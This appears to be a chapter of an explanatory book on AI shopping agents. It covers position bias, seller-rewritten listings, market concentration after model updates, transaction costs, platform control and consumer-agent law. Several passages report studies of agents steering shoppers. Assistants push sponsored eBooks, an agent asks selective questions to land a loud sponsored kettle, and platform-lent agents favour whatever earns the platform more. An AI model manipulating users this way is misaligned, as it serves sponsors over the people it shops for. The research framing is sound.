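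Sellers can respond with software of their own. Allouah and colleagues gave a second language model a picture of the page and the market shares, and asked it to rewrite one product's description without inventing features. They compared 200 choices before the change with 200 after it, using the same shuffled positions. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In three-quarters of cases the change was not statistically significant, but a few products gained much more than the average, including a phone cover whose share rose by 23.6 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Only one seller's description was rewritten in each test, so the gains might shrink if all eight sellers rewrote theirs.

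The simulated shop was simpler than a real one. Agents could not scroll or read reviews, had no information about the person they were shopping for, and named the product they would buy but did not go through a checkout.

### When everyone has the same shopper

Allouah and colleagues also found that an agent often buys mostly a few products and never picks some of the others. This matters little if one person uses the agent, but it could reshape a market if thousands do. In this invented example, 1,000 people want a kettle, and three similar ones are on sale.

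| | Kettle A | Kettle B | Kettle C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People choose for themselves | 400 | 350 | 250 |
| Everyone uses the same agent | 900 | 100 | 0 |
| The agent's developer updates the model | 50 | 150 | 800 |

People who choose for themselves make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. But when they all use one model, its biases push every purchase in the same direction. If an update makes the model recommend a different kettle, the maker of the old favorite loses most of its sales, even though its kettle, its price and customers' tastes haven't changed.

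The later version of the study reports that updates can drastically reshuffle market shares. Quality can't easily explain this, since the products stay the same when a developer releases a new model. This makes it harder to dismiss concentration as harmless on the grounds that A is simply the best kettle. In a later summary of the same research, Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview among the models. Agents had become better over time at simple tasks with one clearly best option, such as finding the cheapest of several otherwise identical products, but strong position biases remained and differed between versions. Developers have since replaced these models too, so the exact figures are a poor guide to what Muse or Dots would buy today.

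Real markets will probably be less concentrated than the simulated one, because people use different agents and ask for different things. If one shopper wants a quiet kettle and another wants a red one, an agent with that information is more likely to buy them different kettles.

### Breaking a tie or ignoring the price

An agent that always buys the first product listed may be harmless when two pairs of headphones are identical and cost the same, since it has to pick one somehow. But its choices can mislead a researcher who lists each pair first half the time. Both pairs will sell equally often, so the agent will seem to be weighing them evenly when it is only following the list.

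*A Cue's Hidden Price*, a study from October 2026, measures how much more the first product can cost before a shopping agent switches to the second. At equal prices, every model in the study almost always chose the first. For price-sensitive models, first place was worth at most 3.2%, or about $3 on a $100 product, so position mattered mainly when prices were nearly equal. First place was worth 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for two small models, Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B.

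*Does Rank Still Matter?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026) found that a product's position in a list mainly affected the choices of agents set to a lower reasoning effort, which worked through less text before choosing. More effort reduced the disadvantage of being in the middle of the list for every model that had shown it. Wadi and Ma suggest that a listing's content may matter more than its position. But effort costs money, and Landymore notes that agents cost more to run than chatbots while Muse is free to use, so a company may be tempted to reduce its agent's reasoning effort.

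In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that agents' decisions shifted predictably and substantially in consumer-choice experiments. They call agents "strongly biased choosers", even though agents don't share the mental limits that help to explain people's biases.

In all these experiments, software shopped for imaginary customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), by Salvi and colleagues, involved real people choosing from a real catalogue of eBooks. According to *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), which summarises their two experiments with 2,012 participants, the researchers picked the sponsored books at random. Many more people chose those books when an assistant actively promoted them in conversation than when they were placed prominently in ordinary search results. Participants could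 keep their book or take a dollar instead, and the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in how many kept it. This is some evidence that persuasion did not leave people with books they didn't want, but a dollar is a crude measure of satisfaction. The participants also made the final choice themselves, which a person with a shopping agent may not do.

*Selective Elicitation* examines how an agent can subtly influence a purchase through the questions it asks. For example, an agent buying a kettle could ask about colour and size but not noise, then choose a loud sponsored model without telling the shopper anything false. The study used synthetic shoppers, so it can't show how often this happens to real ones.

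### Cheap searches and crowded markets

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that much of how the economy is organised depends on transaction costs, the costs of using markets. These include the costs of finding out prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking that people keep to them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, argue that AI agents could do these jobs at very low cost.

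Search is the simplest case. Nora expects to save $2 on a kettle by checking one more shop, but she stops because the check would take ten minutes, which she values at $4. If each check costs her software agent 3 cents in computing, the agent should continue until the expected saving from another check falls below 3 cents. Sellers of good kettles would also gain, because more customers would find them.

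Software agents also change bargaining. Economic models usually assume that people want to finish negotiating quickly because their time is scarce, but an agent can hold many negotiations at once and keep them going for months. Shahidi and colleagues imagine an agent that starts negotiating in January 2026 for a holiday rental in the summer of 2027. They also expect agents to help most where firms profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call.

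Making requests so easy can also cause congestion. Suppose 100 households each need a plumber, 100 plumbers are available, and each quote takes 20 minutes to prepare. If each household asks for three quotes, plumbers spend an average of an hour on quotes for every job they get. If each household's agent asks for 30, they spend ten hours. Every household has a reason to ask for more quotes, whatever the others do, but the combined requests may lead plumbers to raise their prices or stop quoting. Shahidi and colleagues point to employers who already receive large numbers of AI-written job applications. One remedy is to charge for requests, as the internet company Cloudflare lets website owners do when automated programs visit their pages.

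Sellers may also make prices harder to compare. If agents sort kettles by price, a shop can advertise one for $25 and add a $9 handling fee at the last step. An agent can go through the checkout to find the fee, but the shop can then make the fee depend on something the agent doesn't know yet. Economists once expected the internet to eliminate price differences between sellers, but it largely didn't. Agents could even increase these differences by matching shoppers with products more closely, much as personalised listings let hotels charge more.

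Alavi and Nozari (2026) argue in *When Agents Shop for You* that sellers can infer what a customer is willing to pay from how her agent describes her, even if it never mentions a budget. For example, describing her as "a busy surgeon who needs something reliable" can help a seller find her a suitable kettle, but it can also help the seller decide how much to charge her.

Shahidi and colleagues expect rational agents to resist the nudges and puffery that work on people. Experiments so far give this mixed support. Agents penalised sponsored products, but they strongly favoured products that the platform endorsed and those at the top of the page. Following an endorsement may be rational, because in a real shop the endorsed product may well be better, but it also lets the platform influence agents it doesn't own.

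### Whom does the agent work for?

Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which follow a user's instructions across platforms, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A bowling-shoe agent is convenient and has better data about the platform's products, but it may steer people towards whatever earns the platform more and never search elsewhere. A bring-your-own agent can compare platforms, but the platforms may slow it down or block it.

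Few people will build their own agents, so even a bring-your-own agent usually belongs to a company. When Meta's Muse shops at an independent retailer, it is working for its user on somebody else's site, but when it haggles on Facebook Marketplace, Meta runs both the agent and the market. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover Muse's costs with fees on the purchases the agent makes, so Meta also has more to gain when Muse buys a kettle than when it advises Nora to keep her old one.

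In the law review article *Consumer Agents*, Van Loo (2026) argues that businesses have long prevented consumers from getting independent help. Amazon has used legal threats and changes to its code to block ChatGPT's shopping research service and a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity. Other firms have claimed that such tools break their terms of service, infringe trademarks, trespass on their computers or violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. American Airlines sought an injunction over an app that showed passengers all their frequent-flier balances in one place, even though the passengers had given the app permission.

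These claims can be effective without succeeding in court. The developer of Unfollow Everything, a tool that let people clear their Facebook feeds, received a letter from Facebook demanding that he stop. He later advised other developers that fighting a large technology company could take years of their lives, regardless of who was right. Van Loo acknowledges that nobody has studied how many start-ups such threats have affected.

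Van Loo traces the problem to the 1930s, when American lawmakers strengthened the unions and brokers that helped workers and investors but did nothing similar for consumers. He wants the law to give agents access to the markets they need and to impose duties of loyalty on some agents. Home buying shows why access alone is not enough. Until the 1990s, an American buyer might spend weeks with an estate agent who legally owed loyalty to the seller. By 2023, about 90% of buyers had an agent who represented them.

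Platforms have reasonable objections to outside agents. Shahidi and colleagues note that these agents use product data that platforms pay to collect, check and protect, and that platforms may invest less in it if they get nothing in return. (Fradkin, one of the chapter's authors, works for Amazon.) Giving software access to people's accounts and money also creates security risks, though Van Loo thinks companies have often used privacy as a pretext. Requiring platforms to admit agents that identify themselves and pay a reasonable charge would address much of the cost objection without letting platforms choose which agents their customers may use.

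### Whose choice was the kettle?

Shopping agents are a better example of adaptive agency than most recommenders. If a kettle is out of stock, the agent tries another shop without being told which one. This counts as evidence under Dennett's test because we can predict the agent's behavior by assuming that it is trying to get Nora a kettle. Like the language models that set prices, the agent normally adapts through its notes rather than through changes to the underlying model.

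A defender of the neutral-tool view can reply that the goal was Nora's. Allouah and colleagues have some evidence that the user's goal does direct the choice. When they told agents to ignore position and put price first, the agents became much more sensitive to price and gave less weight to the platform's endorsement. But when they told agents only to ignore position, products at the top kept most of their advantage, so the bias persisted despite the user's instruction.

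That bias alone doesn't refute the neutral-tool view, since a hammer with a loose head also does things its user doesn't want and is still a tool. But the bias makes transmission harder to defend, because if Nora gets a kettle because it was at the top of the page, the choice doesn't reflect her preferences. Her request also left some of the weighing to the agent, as a search for relevant pages leaves some to the search engine, so two agents could follow her instructions perfectly and choose different kettles.

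Something can get its goal from someone else without being a tool. An estate agent gets her goal from her client, and nobody thinks of her as a tool. Unlike Muse, she has her own reasons for taking the job and can turn it down. The shopping experiments don't test whether software agents have such reasons or can refuse, because they measure what the agents pick after someone has told them to shop.
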